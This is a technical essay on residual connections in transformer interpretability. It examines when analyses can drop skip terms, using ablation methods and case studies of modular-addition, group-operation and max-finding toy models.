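# Residual connections in the mechanistic analysis of transformers: what they carry and when they can be ignored

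## What a residual connection does and what it means to ignore one

A residual connection, or skip connection, is a path in a neural network that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it, unchanged, to the layer's output. If a layer computes f(x) from its input x, the network passes on x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, normally have a skip connection around every layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier designs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group.

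Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal activity, how it computes its output. Skip connections make this easier because each layer adds to its input, so the output can be written as the sum of the original input and what each layer added. They also make it harder because a signal can pass either through each layer or around it, which gives a 24-layer model 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes from input to output. Researchers therefore sometimes leave the skip out of their equations, so that the two matrices on either side of the addition multiply into one that a person can read directly. The analysis then describes a slightly different network from the original, and the question is how much the difference matters.

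### From tokens to scores

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, computes a vector from each, and adds up the weighted vectors. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts each vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.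 The token with the highest score is the model's best guess at the next token.

The word "sublayer" covers attention layers and MLPs alike. In a "pre-norm" model, the usual modern design, each sublayer first rescales the vector it reads, while the skip carries the same vector past in its original form. With $x_{\ell-1}$ for the vector that enters block $\ell$ and $N$ for the rescaling, a block makes two updates:

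$$x_\ell^{\text{mid}} = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(N(x_{\ell-1}))$$

$$x_\ell = x_\ell^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_\ell(N(x_\ell^{\text{mid}}))$$

The MLP reads a vector that already contains the attention layer's output. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream, and whatever a sublayer adds to it is that sublayer's update. Equivalently, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) defines it, the update is the stream after the sublayer minus the stream before it. If $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ stand for the attention and MLP updates of block $\ell$, substituting each equation into the next gives the final stream of a model with $L$ blocks:

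$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The final residual stream is the embedding plus every update, each with weight one. This sum is exact, but later updates depend on earlier ones. The update $m_1$ is a function of $a_1$, so deleting $a_1$ may change every update after it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all sublayers communicate through it. A sublayer's output stays in the stream unless a later sublayer cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel earlier output by reading a vector and writing its negative.

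The normalisation step, $N$, complicates this slightly. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. For any one input, the division multiplies all terms of the sum by the same number, which is why two recent surveys, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leave it out of their block equations. That is reasonable as long as the analysis keeps every term, but the number depends on the entire stream, including any part a researcher wants to ignore.

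The plain sum is also no longer universal. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). As *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) formulates the design, each sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier updates, with learned weights that depend on the updates themselves. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different replacement, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which keeps several parallel streams and mixes them with matrices whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. DeepSeek's earlier paper *mHC* (2025) reports that without this constraint, mixing destroys the skip connection's defining property, that the input can arrive unchanged, and training becomes severely unstable. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability techniques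 assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

### Multiplying out a one-layer model

A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP is the smallest case that shows what a skip connection contributes. Elhage and colleagues start with an even simpler model that has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are $W_U W_E t$, where $t$ is the token's one-hot vector. Because the logits depend only on the current token, the best the model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, and $W_U W_E$ becomes a table of those tendencies.

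Now add the attention layer. Head $h$ reads from a position with a matrix $W_V^h$ and writes with a matrix $W_O^h$, and the product $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ does both at once. Let $A_{ij}^h$ be the weight that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U \Big( W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j \Big)$$

and multiplying out the bracket gives

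$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

The term on the left is the direct path, which carries the token's embedding along the skip to the output without passing through an attention head. The same term makes up the whole zero-layer model, but its role changes when heads are added. Elhage and colleagues found that it then tends to cover word pairs that more general grammatical rules miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The term on the right collects what the heads copy from other positions. Without the skip, only the right-hand term would remain, and the model could use the current token only to the extent that some head attended to it.

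The bracketed product $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is the head's OV circuit. Its rows and columns both correspond to tokens, so each entry measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. The QK circuit is a second product, $W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E$, built from the head's query and key matrices. It gives the attention score between any two tokens, which a softmax turns into the weights $A_{ij}^h$. These weights depend on the text, so the model is not linear, but it becomes linear if one records the weights in one run and holds them fixed in the next.

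Both circuits are composed matrices, which are products of weight matrices that researchers interpret as if each product were a single layer. Elhage and colleagues call them virtual weights and define them, for any two layers, as the earlier layer's output weights multiplied by the later layer's input weights. The layers need not be adjacent, because skip connections carry the earlier layer's output unchanged past the layers between them. A composed matrix between distant layers usually describes a route that exists only because of skip connections, and it omits every other route between the two layers. Researchers can extend the product through many layers of a language model, but each further multiplication omits more routes.

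Reading these matrices can reveal errors a model makes. Elhage and colleagues noticed that one head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one matrix determines where the head attends and another determines what it copies. They often found such errors in their one-layer models. Each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

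With an MLP in the block the multiplication has to stop at the nonlinear function. For a one-layer transformer, and again without normalisation, the logits are

$$W_U\, x^{\text{mid}} + W_U W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x^{\text{mid}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's two matrices. The skip around the MLP supplies everything before the plus sign.

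### Three operations that all count as ignoring the skip

The mildest way to ignore a residual connection is to drop $W_U x^{\text{mid}}$ from the formula above while leaving the trained model unchanged. The logits in the shortened formula are a single matrix, $W_U W_{\text{out}}$, applied to the MLP's neuron activations, and each column of that matrix gives one neuron's effect on every logit. Nobody has yet checked whether the shortened formula predicts the model's output, or how closely.

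Switching the skip off is an experiment on the trained model. The MLP still receives $x^{\text{mid}}$ as its input, but a replacement is added to the sum instead of the copy that would have gone around the MLP. The researcher runs the model this way and measures how much its accuracy or loss changes (loss is the average prediction error, in natural-log units, so lower is better). The result can support or refute an analysis that drops the skip term.

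One can also train a new model without the skip, which will give it different weights throughout from those of the ordinary model. If the new model works, the task does not require a skip. An ordinary model trained on the same task may still rely heavily on its skips, so the new model's success does not justify leaving the skip term out of an explanation of the ordinary one.

None of these is the same as removing a sublayer, which is a far more common experiment. Removing the sublayer turns $x + f(x)$ into $x$, while removing the skip turns it into $f(x)$. Exactly half of all routes through a model go through any given sublayer and half go around it, so the two experiments cut opposite halves. Their effects on the stream are less symmetrical. Removing the first MLP of a two-block model deletes one update, $m_1$, and leaves $x_0 + a_1$ for the second block to read. Removing the skip around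 that MLP leaves only $m_1$, so the embedding and the attention update are missing from the stream that every later sublayer reads, except for whatever the MLP copied into its output.

A model may need both a layer and the skip connection around it. The small transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which adds numbers modulo a prime, has a loss close to zero. Zeroing its attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, and zeroing the skip around them raised it to 19.1. Both are much worse than random guessing.

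Elhage and colleagues used sublayer removal to measure what the direct path contributes by itself. They ran a two-layer attention-only model and recorded its attention weights. They then ran it again with those weights fixed but replaced each head's output with zeros, so that only the embedding reached the logits, and recorded the loss. In each later run, they added back the head outputs saved from the run before, which included paths through one head first and then paths through two. An experiment like this shows what the direct path can do alone. It does not test what the heads can do without that path, because the skip connections stay in place throughout.

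The word "residual" is also ambiguous. In statistics, a residual is what a prediction fails to capture, and machine-learning papers use the word in that sense too. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), for instance, defines a residual as a value vector minus the model's prediction of it. Even Elhage and colleagues, who prefer the name "residual stream", at one point call the direct path a kind of "residual" because it accounts for what the other terms leave unexplained. An author who writes that "the residual is small" may be describing a good fit rather than the skip connection.

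### What to put in place of the missing part

Researchers switch off part of a model by replacing its value, which they call ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines several kinds that apply to any component, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer. If the component has the value $A(x)$ on input $x$, zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, where $x'$ is another input drawn at random from the set. When the component is a skip, $A(x)$ is the copy of the stream that the skip carries, and the ablation leaves the sublayer's own input unchanged.

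All three replacements remove the component's information about the particular input. Li and Janson call this deletion, and it is normally what the experimenter wants to measure. But each replacement also inserts a new value, and they call the resulting harm spoofing. The model may process the input as though it were a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. A resampled value is realistic in itself, but it can be inconsistent with everything else in the stream. With zeros, the inserted value may be one that the component never outputs.

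Because all components share one stream, the damage from ablating one component spreads to later ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain why zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation, since zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside the range they were trained on. The paper's experiments supported this, as a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

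Li and Janson used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. They reasoned that any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences that must be completed with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from the zeros themselves.

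Zero ablation can still be useful. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used it for their main experiments on five language models, and their conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead. They also compared each result with the damage from removing randomly chosen components of the same number and type, which guards against reading too much into a performance drop that any removal would have caused.

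Later sublayers always receive the stream as a large vector in training, so setting a skip connection to zero is a very unnatural intervention. If the model then collapses, this is only weak evidence that it needed the information on that path, but if the output hardly changes, there is a strong case for dropping the term. Mean ablation supports a slightly narrower claim. If the model still works after it, the skip connection does not need to carry anything specific to the input, but the model may still depend on the constant that the mean supplies.

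### Why a small vector can have a large effect

A vector can't be ignored just because it is short. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the stream in a pre-norm model grows with depth because every update enters with the same weight, so each layer's share shrinks. A late update can therefore look negligible if judged by length.

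Adding an update of (0.2, −0.4) to a two-coordinate stream of (3, 1) gives (3.2, 0.6). The update's length is √0.2, about 0.45, which is 14% of the original stream's length of √10, about 3.16. The new stream points in nearly the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. But if the output score is the second coordinate alone, the update lowers it from 1 to 0.6, a 40% drop.

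An update's effect on the score depends on how far it points along the direction that the output reads. An update of (2, 0) would be more than four times as long as the one above but would not change the score. The same holds when the skip is ignored. If the stream had been (3, 0), dropping it would have discarded a vector almost seven times as long as the update without changing the score, since the whole score of −0.4 came from the update.

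If the model normalises the stream, the effect of removing the skip also depends on whether the divisor is recomputed. Suppose the model divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries before it reads the score, as many current models do. For (3.2, 0.6) the divisor is 2.30 and the score is 0.26. A researcher who drops the skip on paper and keeps the full model's divisor gets −0.4 / 2.30, or −0.17. If the researcher instead switches the skip off in the running model, the model computes a new divisor from what is left, (0.2, −0.4). That divisor is only 0.32, so the score is −1.26, about seven times the score calculated on paper.

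## Modular addition: dropping the skip around the MLP

In the example above, dropping the skip on paper and switching it off in the running model gave different scores because the model recomputed its divisor. If a model has no normalisation and the skip leads straight to the unembedding, the two operations give identical logits. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* studies an addition model of this kind and explains almost completely how it adds, so the model is a good example of what an explanation gains and loses by leaving out the skip around the MLP.

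### How the model adds

The model receives three tokens, *a*, *b* and "=", where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 112. At the "=" position it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so for 100 and 30 the answer is 17. The model has one block with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream has 128 entries. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest. It memorised the training questions early but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and the researchers set out to explain it.

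The trained model treats numbers as angles. On a clock face, adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means turning the hand further, and passing 12 takes care of the remainder. The model does this on a circle with 113 marks, and it uses several circles at once. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation then runs as follows:

1. The embedding matrix gives each number its position on every circle, as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.
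2. The attention heads bring both numbers to the "=" position. Together with the MLP they compute the position of the sum, using the school identities for adding two angles. If $\theta_a$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\theta_b$ for $w_k b$, the cosine of the sum is $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$, and its sine is $\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output matrices multiply these values by $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ and add the results, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This wave reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.
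4. The model adds up the waves from all circles.

A single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. For 100 + 30, the wave with $k = 14$ gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. The wave with $k = 35$ also gives 17 a score of 1, but it gives 25 a score of −0.990, so the two waves together clearly separate 17 from 25. The model in the paper uses five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call its key frequencies.

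### What becomes readable without the skip

Let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_=$ be the vectors that enter the block at the three positions, each the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Head $h$ gives the weights $A_a^h$ and $A_b^h$ to the two numbers. The "=" position pays only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention to itself, and removing that share did not affect performance, so the equations here leave it out:

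$$x^{\text{mid}} = x_= + \sum_h W_{OV}^h \big(A_a^h x_a + A_b^h x_b\big)$$

$$n = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, x^{\text{mid}} + b_{\text{in}})$$

$$\text{logits} = W_U W_{\text{out}}\, n + W_U\, x^{\text{mid}}$$

Here $n$ holds the activations of the 512 neurons and $b_{\text{in}}$ is a fixed bias. The researchers call the product $W_L = W_U W_{\text{out}}$ the neuron-logit map. Dropping the skip around the MLP removes $W_U x^{\text{mid}}$ and leaves

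$$\text{logits} \approx W_L\, n$$

The entries of $W_L$ are the same in both formulas, so any pattern in them exists whether or not the skip matters. But $W_L$ explains more of the output without the skip. Understanding the neurons and $W_L$ is then enough to understand the logits, whereas with the skip an analyst would also have to work out what the attention heads contribute directly through $W_U$.

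Ignoring the skip connection around the MLP also determines which matrix to study. If only the MLP's output reaches $W_U$, any invertible linear change to the 128 coordinates between $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_U$ can be undone in $W_U$, leaving the logits the same. Only the product of the two matrices, $W_L$, then affects the output, so the researchers treat $W_L$ as the meaningful matrix rather than either factor.

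The matrix has 113 rows and 512 columns, or 57,856 entries, but ten patterns describe nearly all of it:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \Big( \cos(w_k)\, u_k^\top + \sin(w_k)\, v_k^\top \Big)$$

The sum runs over the five key frequencies. Here $\cos(w_k)$ is the list of 113 values $\cos(w_k c)$, one for each possible answer $c$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. The part of $W_L$ that this formula misses has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, so $W_L$ is close to rank 10. The neurons can therefore influence the logits in essentially ten independent ways, out of a possible 113.

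Given this structure, if the model uses the algorithm above, summing the neurons with weights $u_k$ should give a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$, and summing them with weights $v_k$ should give a multiple of $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A single term of that form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten sums. For $u_{14}$, the two largest terms were $44.6\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$ and $-43.6\sin(w_{14}a)\sin(w_{14}b)$, which add up to almost exactly a multiple of $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$.

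For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's activations. The 44 neurons with frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency.

### Testing the shortened formula

Setting the MLP skip to zero in this model produces exactly the logits of the shortened formula, so the ablation tests the formula directly. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers ran this ablation and when they replaced the skip with its average over inputs. The table compares the losses with those from other changes to the same trained model. The loss for guessing is ln 113, which comes from giving all answers equal probability.

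| Change to the trained model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of $W_L$ in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the MLP skip with its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Set the MLP skip to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Guess at random | 4.73 |
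| Remove the ten directions of $W_L$ from the neuron activations | 5.27 |
| Set the attention skip to zero | 19.1 |
| Set the attention heads to zero | 24.3 |

The researchers acknowledged that the loss rose significantly without the skip connection around the MLP, but concluded they could ignore the connection because the loss had started so low.

Most of the rise came from losing information about the particular question. Mean ablation, which removes only that information, accounts for 72% of the increase under zero ablation. The skip does have something useful to carry. Two of the heads weight *a* and *b* by amounts that themselves vary as waves, roughly $0.5 \pm \alpha(\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b)$ plus a similar sine term, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are again the angles of the two numbers. When a head multiplies these weights by the sines it copies, the product includes

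$$\alpha\,(\cos\theta_a - \cos\theta_b)(\sin\theta_a - \sin\theta_b)$$

and expanding the brackets gives a term $-\alpha \sin(w_k(a+b))$. The attention layer thus produces a little of the answer before the MLP has done anything, and the skip can take it straight to the unembedding. That may be why the loss rises, although the ablation can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as the skip cancelling small errors in the MLP's output.

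### Accuracy and loss disagree about "negligible"

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest score, while loss also depends on how far ahead it is. When the loss on a question is tiny, it is approximately the sum of $e^{-m}$ over all wrong answers, where $m$ is the correct answer's lead over each of them. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a lead of about 15 if one wrong answer accounts for all of it, or about 20 if all 112 wrong answers are equally far behind. Zero ablation multiplies the loss by 3.8, which reduces the lead by ln 3.8, or about 1.3. This conversion treats every question alike, whereas the published losses are averages, but it shows how the loss can nearly quadruple without changing the accuracy.

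The paper applies a stricter standard to other components. The researchers argued that parts of the model were noise because removing them left the loss about the same or lowered it. Replacing most of the neurons with formulas raised the loss by 3%, and deleting every frequency except the key ones lowered it by 70%. Removing the MLP skip triples or quadruples the loss, so by the same standard the skip is a small but working part of the model.

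The skip is still safe to ignore when identifying which algorithm the model uses, because the sum of waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explains 95% of the variance in the full model's logits, skip included. But the skip is needed to explain why the loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, because the formula without it predicts a loss nearly four times too high.

Dropping the skip does not undermine the main results of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which are about how loss changes during training. The paper tracks two losses, one with only the key frequencies and one with everything else, and both come from filtering the complete model's logits. The researchers used $W_L$ to find the key frequencies in their other training runs, but measuring the losses did not require the skip to be small. The ablation figures describe one model at the end of training. The skip could account for a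 larger share of the output earlier, while the model is still memorising.

### The attention skip carries a constant

From the loss of 19.1, the researchers concluded that the attention skip is crucial to the model. Their equations support a narrower claim.

The logits come only from the "=" position. Because the model has a single attention layer, the other two positions can't affect the logits after that layer, so the attention skip matters only at "=". There it carries $x_=$, the embedding of the "=" token plus the embedding of the third position, which is the same for all 12,769 questions. The paper notes that this vector is constant and uses that to simplify the attention scores, but not to interpret the ablation.

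The attention skip therefore carries no information about *a* or *b*. It is the same vector, $x_=$, for every input, so mean or resample ablation would replace it with an identical copy and leave the loss at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. This is a deduction from the equations. Of the three ablations, the paper reports only zero ablation, which raises the loss to 19.1. In Li and Janson's terms, that whole rise is spoofing rather than deletion.

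The model needs the constant as an offset. The MLP's input contains $W_{\text{in}} x_=$, which adds a fixed amount to each neuron's input, just as the bias $b_{\text{in}}$ does. This offset helps determine which pairs of numbers activate each neuron, and zeroing the skip shifts the activation threshold of all 512 neurons. The constant also reaches the logits directly through the MLP skip, but the model works without that route, so nearly all of the damage must come from the effect on the neurons.

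One could therefore delete the attention skip and add $W_{\text{in}} x_=$ to the bias without changing any neuron's activation. The logits would lose only $W_U x_=$, a fixed amount for each answer, which an output bias could restore.

Zeroing the heads, by contrast, makes the model give the same output for every question, since nothing else brings *a* and *b* to the "=" position. A constant output could have a loss as low as 4.73 by spreading its probability evenly, so about 19.6 of the 24.3 loss must come from high scores for wrong answers.

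The deduction depends on the last token always being "=". In a language model, the last token is part of the text, so the skip around attention carries information about the text, and the relative importance of the two skips needs a separate test.

### When the last position holds one of the numbers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar models to add *a* and *b* modulo 59, but left out the "=" token. Their models gave the answer at the position of *b*, so the attention skip carried the embedding of *b*.

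They found that small changes to the architecture led models to learn different algorithms. They called the one described above the clock. The other, the pizza, starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\cos\!\big(w_k \tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(w_k \tfrac{a+b}{2}\big),\ \sin\!\big(w_k \tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the model only has to identify the line. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. The two algorithms also produce different logits. For one circle, the clock's are proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and the pizza's are proportional to

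$$\big|\cos\!\big(w_k \tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The additional factor is close to zero when *a* and *b* lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and the lines are hard to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues found that a model with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while a model with all its attention weights fixed to a constant learned the pizza algorithm. When they tested the second model one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

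With constant attention, they argued, the transformer is really just an MLP. Their appendix first writes the model with both skips. If $M$ is the sum of the heads' OV matrices, the stream after the attention layer is

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x_b + M(x_a + x_b)$$

They then removed both skips from the equations, which leaves a chain of linear layers with one ReLU in the middle, applied to $x_a + x_b$. They gave no measurements to justify either omission. Dropping the attention skip changes the model more here than in the modulo-113 case because it deletes a copy of one of the inputs.

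Another of their results provides an indirect check on the attention skip. To distinguish the two algorithms, they compared the gradients of each logit with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99.37% in the constant-attention model and 33.36% in the model with ordinary attention. In the equation above, *a* reaches the logits only through $M$, while *b* also passes through the skip. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $x^{\text{mid}}$, the gradient for *a* is $M^\top g$ and the gradient for *b* is $M^\top g + g$. For these to be almost parallel, $g$ must either be short compared with $M^\top g$ or point in nearly the same direction. If $g$ were at right angles to $M^\top g$, a similarity of 99.37% would mean that $g$ is about 11% as long as $M^\top g$.

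This is again a deduction, and the similarity alone can't rule out a long $g$ that happens to point the same way. Zhong and colleagues also retrained their models with an "=" token added, which makes the attention skip constant again, and found very similar results. This suggests that the algorithms do not depend on the copy of *b*. Neither finding is evidence about the MLP skip, which carries $x^{\text{mid}}$ after the heads have mixed the two numbers.

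They were more careful about another simplification. They trained a network of plain layers, with no skips, which also learned the pizza algorithm. A ReLU between its last two matrices would normally prevent multiplying them together. When they removed it, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷, so they had good grounds for treating the two matrices as one.

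### A check across 151 models

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) contains the most extensive check of the MLP skip, in a single appendix chart. The paper studies pizza models that add modulo 59, with an "=" token and every attention weight fixed at one half. Its main text drops the MLP skip on the grounds that both earlier papers had found its contribution to be small, although only the modulo-113 paper had measured it, and in a clock model. The appendix chart covers 151 models trained from different random seeds, and in most of them the skip caused less than 3% of the variance in the logits.

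This is much broader than an ablation of one model, but it measures the size of the skip's contribution, not its effect. Yip and colleagues did not report the accuracy or loss without the skip. 3% of the variance is about 17% of the standard deviation, which could matter when the correct answer is only narrowly ahead.

With the skip gone, the logits became a sum over neurons, and this let them explain how the MLP does its part. Each neuron responds most strongly at a particular angle $\varphi$ on its circle, and the corresponding column of $W_L$ has an angle of almost exactly $2\varphi$. The angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

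$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\!\big(w_k \tfrac{a+b}{2} + \varphi\big)\big]\,\cos(w_k c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under a curve. In the model examined most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. An upper limit on this error, derived from the weights alone without running the model on every input, was 48% to 70%. This limit applies only to the MLP's term, so a worst-case guarantee for the whole model would also need a bound on the skip.

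The same paper shows how a small term can change an explanation. The model should have had pizza logits, but the clock formula fitted its full logits better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a much weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds to the correct answer's score when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak. An analysis that kept only the main frequencies would have missed this wave and predicted the wrong logits. The MLP skip did not cause the difference.

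### Other groups, and multiplication

The integers modulo 113 under addition form a group, a set of elements that can be combined and undone. Another group is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found that small networks handle many groups with a generalised version of the clock. The network represents each element $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$. To combine $a$ and $b$, it multiplies their matrices, then scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

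Their main network has no skip around the MLP. It concatenates the embeddings of *a* and *b*, passes them through 128 ReLU neurons and unembeds the result, so $W_U$ alone connects the neurons to the logits. They also trained transformers with the same design as the modulo-113 model on seven groups, with four runs for each. For these they used $W_L$ and ignored the skip because they found it was of little use to the model, though they gave no figure for this.

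The patterns that the algorithm predicts explained between 97.4% and 99.97% of the variance in $W_L$, depending on the group. But $W_L$ would look the same if the skip were important, so this result can't replace an ablation.

The argument from a low starting loss also doesn't apply to every group. The transformers' average test loss was 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ on $S_5$ but 0.049 on $A_5$, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. If removing the skip multiplied the loss by 3.8, as it did for addition, the average for $A_5$ would rise to about 0.19, which would be hard to dismiss. We don't know whether the factor would be similar for $A_5$.

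Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* without assuming that the MLP skip can be ignored. They trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 165, where multiplication by some numbers can't be undone. They kept both skips in their equations and compared their predictions with the full model's logits, so their results hold whatever the MLP skip contributes. They confirmed that the "=" token pays almost no attention to itself, but did not report testing the MLP skip.

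Chen and colleagues' formula explained between 71.2% and 99.4% of the variance in the logits, depending on which factors the numbers share with 165. For the weaker fits, they suggest nonlinear scaling or corrections specific to some groups of numbers. The skip is another possible explanation, since it carries the attention layer's output around the MLP to the logits. They also trained a version with no attention or residual stream, which learned faster and performed equally well. Multiplication therefore does not require a skip, though their transformer may still use the one it has. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave ablations to future work. Two possible ablations, zeroing the MLP skip and replacing it with its average, would require no new training.

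## Finding the largest number: a bound on the ignored path

Ablating a skip connection shows what happens on the inputs a researcher runs. A researcher can also calculate from the weights the most a skip could change the output, which covers inputs nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) does this for 151 small transformers that read four numbers and output the largest, keeping the skip in the equations and bounding its effect. The results show how such a bound can justify dropping a skip, and how it can become useless when the skip does very little.

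### How the models find the largest number

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model should output the largest at the last position. For 12, 50, 7, 31, that is 50. Each model was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. The 151 models differ only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy over all sequences is 0.9992, or about 13,000 wrong answers per model.

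The models have a 32-dimensional residual stream and one attention layer with a single head, but no MLP and no normalisation. Their logits are therefore the sum of the head's contribution and that of the direct path from the last token. Unlike the "=" in the modular addition models, the last token is one of the input numbers, so the direct path carries information about the input, including the answer when that number is the largest.

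The head's QK circuit gives larger numbers higher attention scores, almost regardless of the last token. The score rises by 1.236 on average from one number to the next, so after the softmax, 50 gets $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times as much attention as 49. The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to by raising that number's logit, on average to 21.7 above the others. Copying breaks down for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences have a maximum that small.

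Gross and colleagues concluded that the direct path contributes negligibly, because its entries have an absolute size of about 2.54, compared with the OV circuit's gap of 21.7. They did not report ablating it, but they ablated another small term, the effect of position on the attention scores, and accuracy hardly changed (0.9993 instead of 0.9992).

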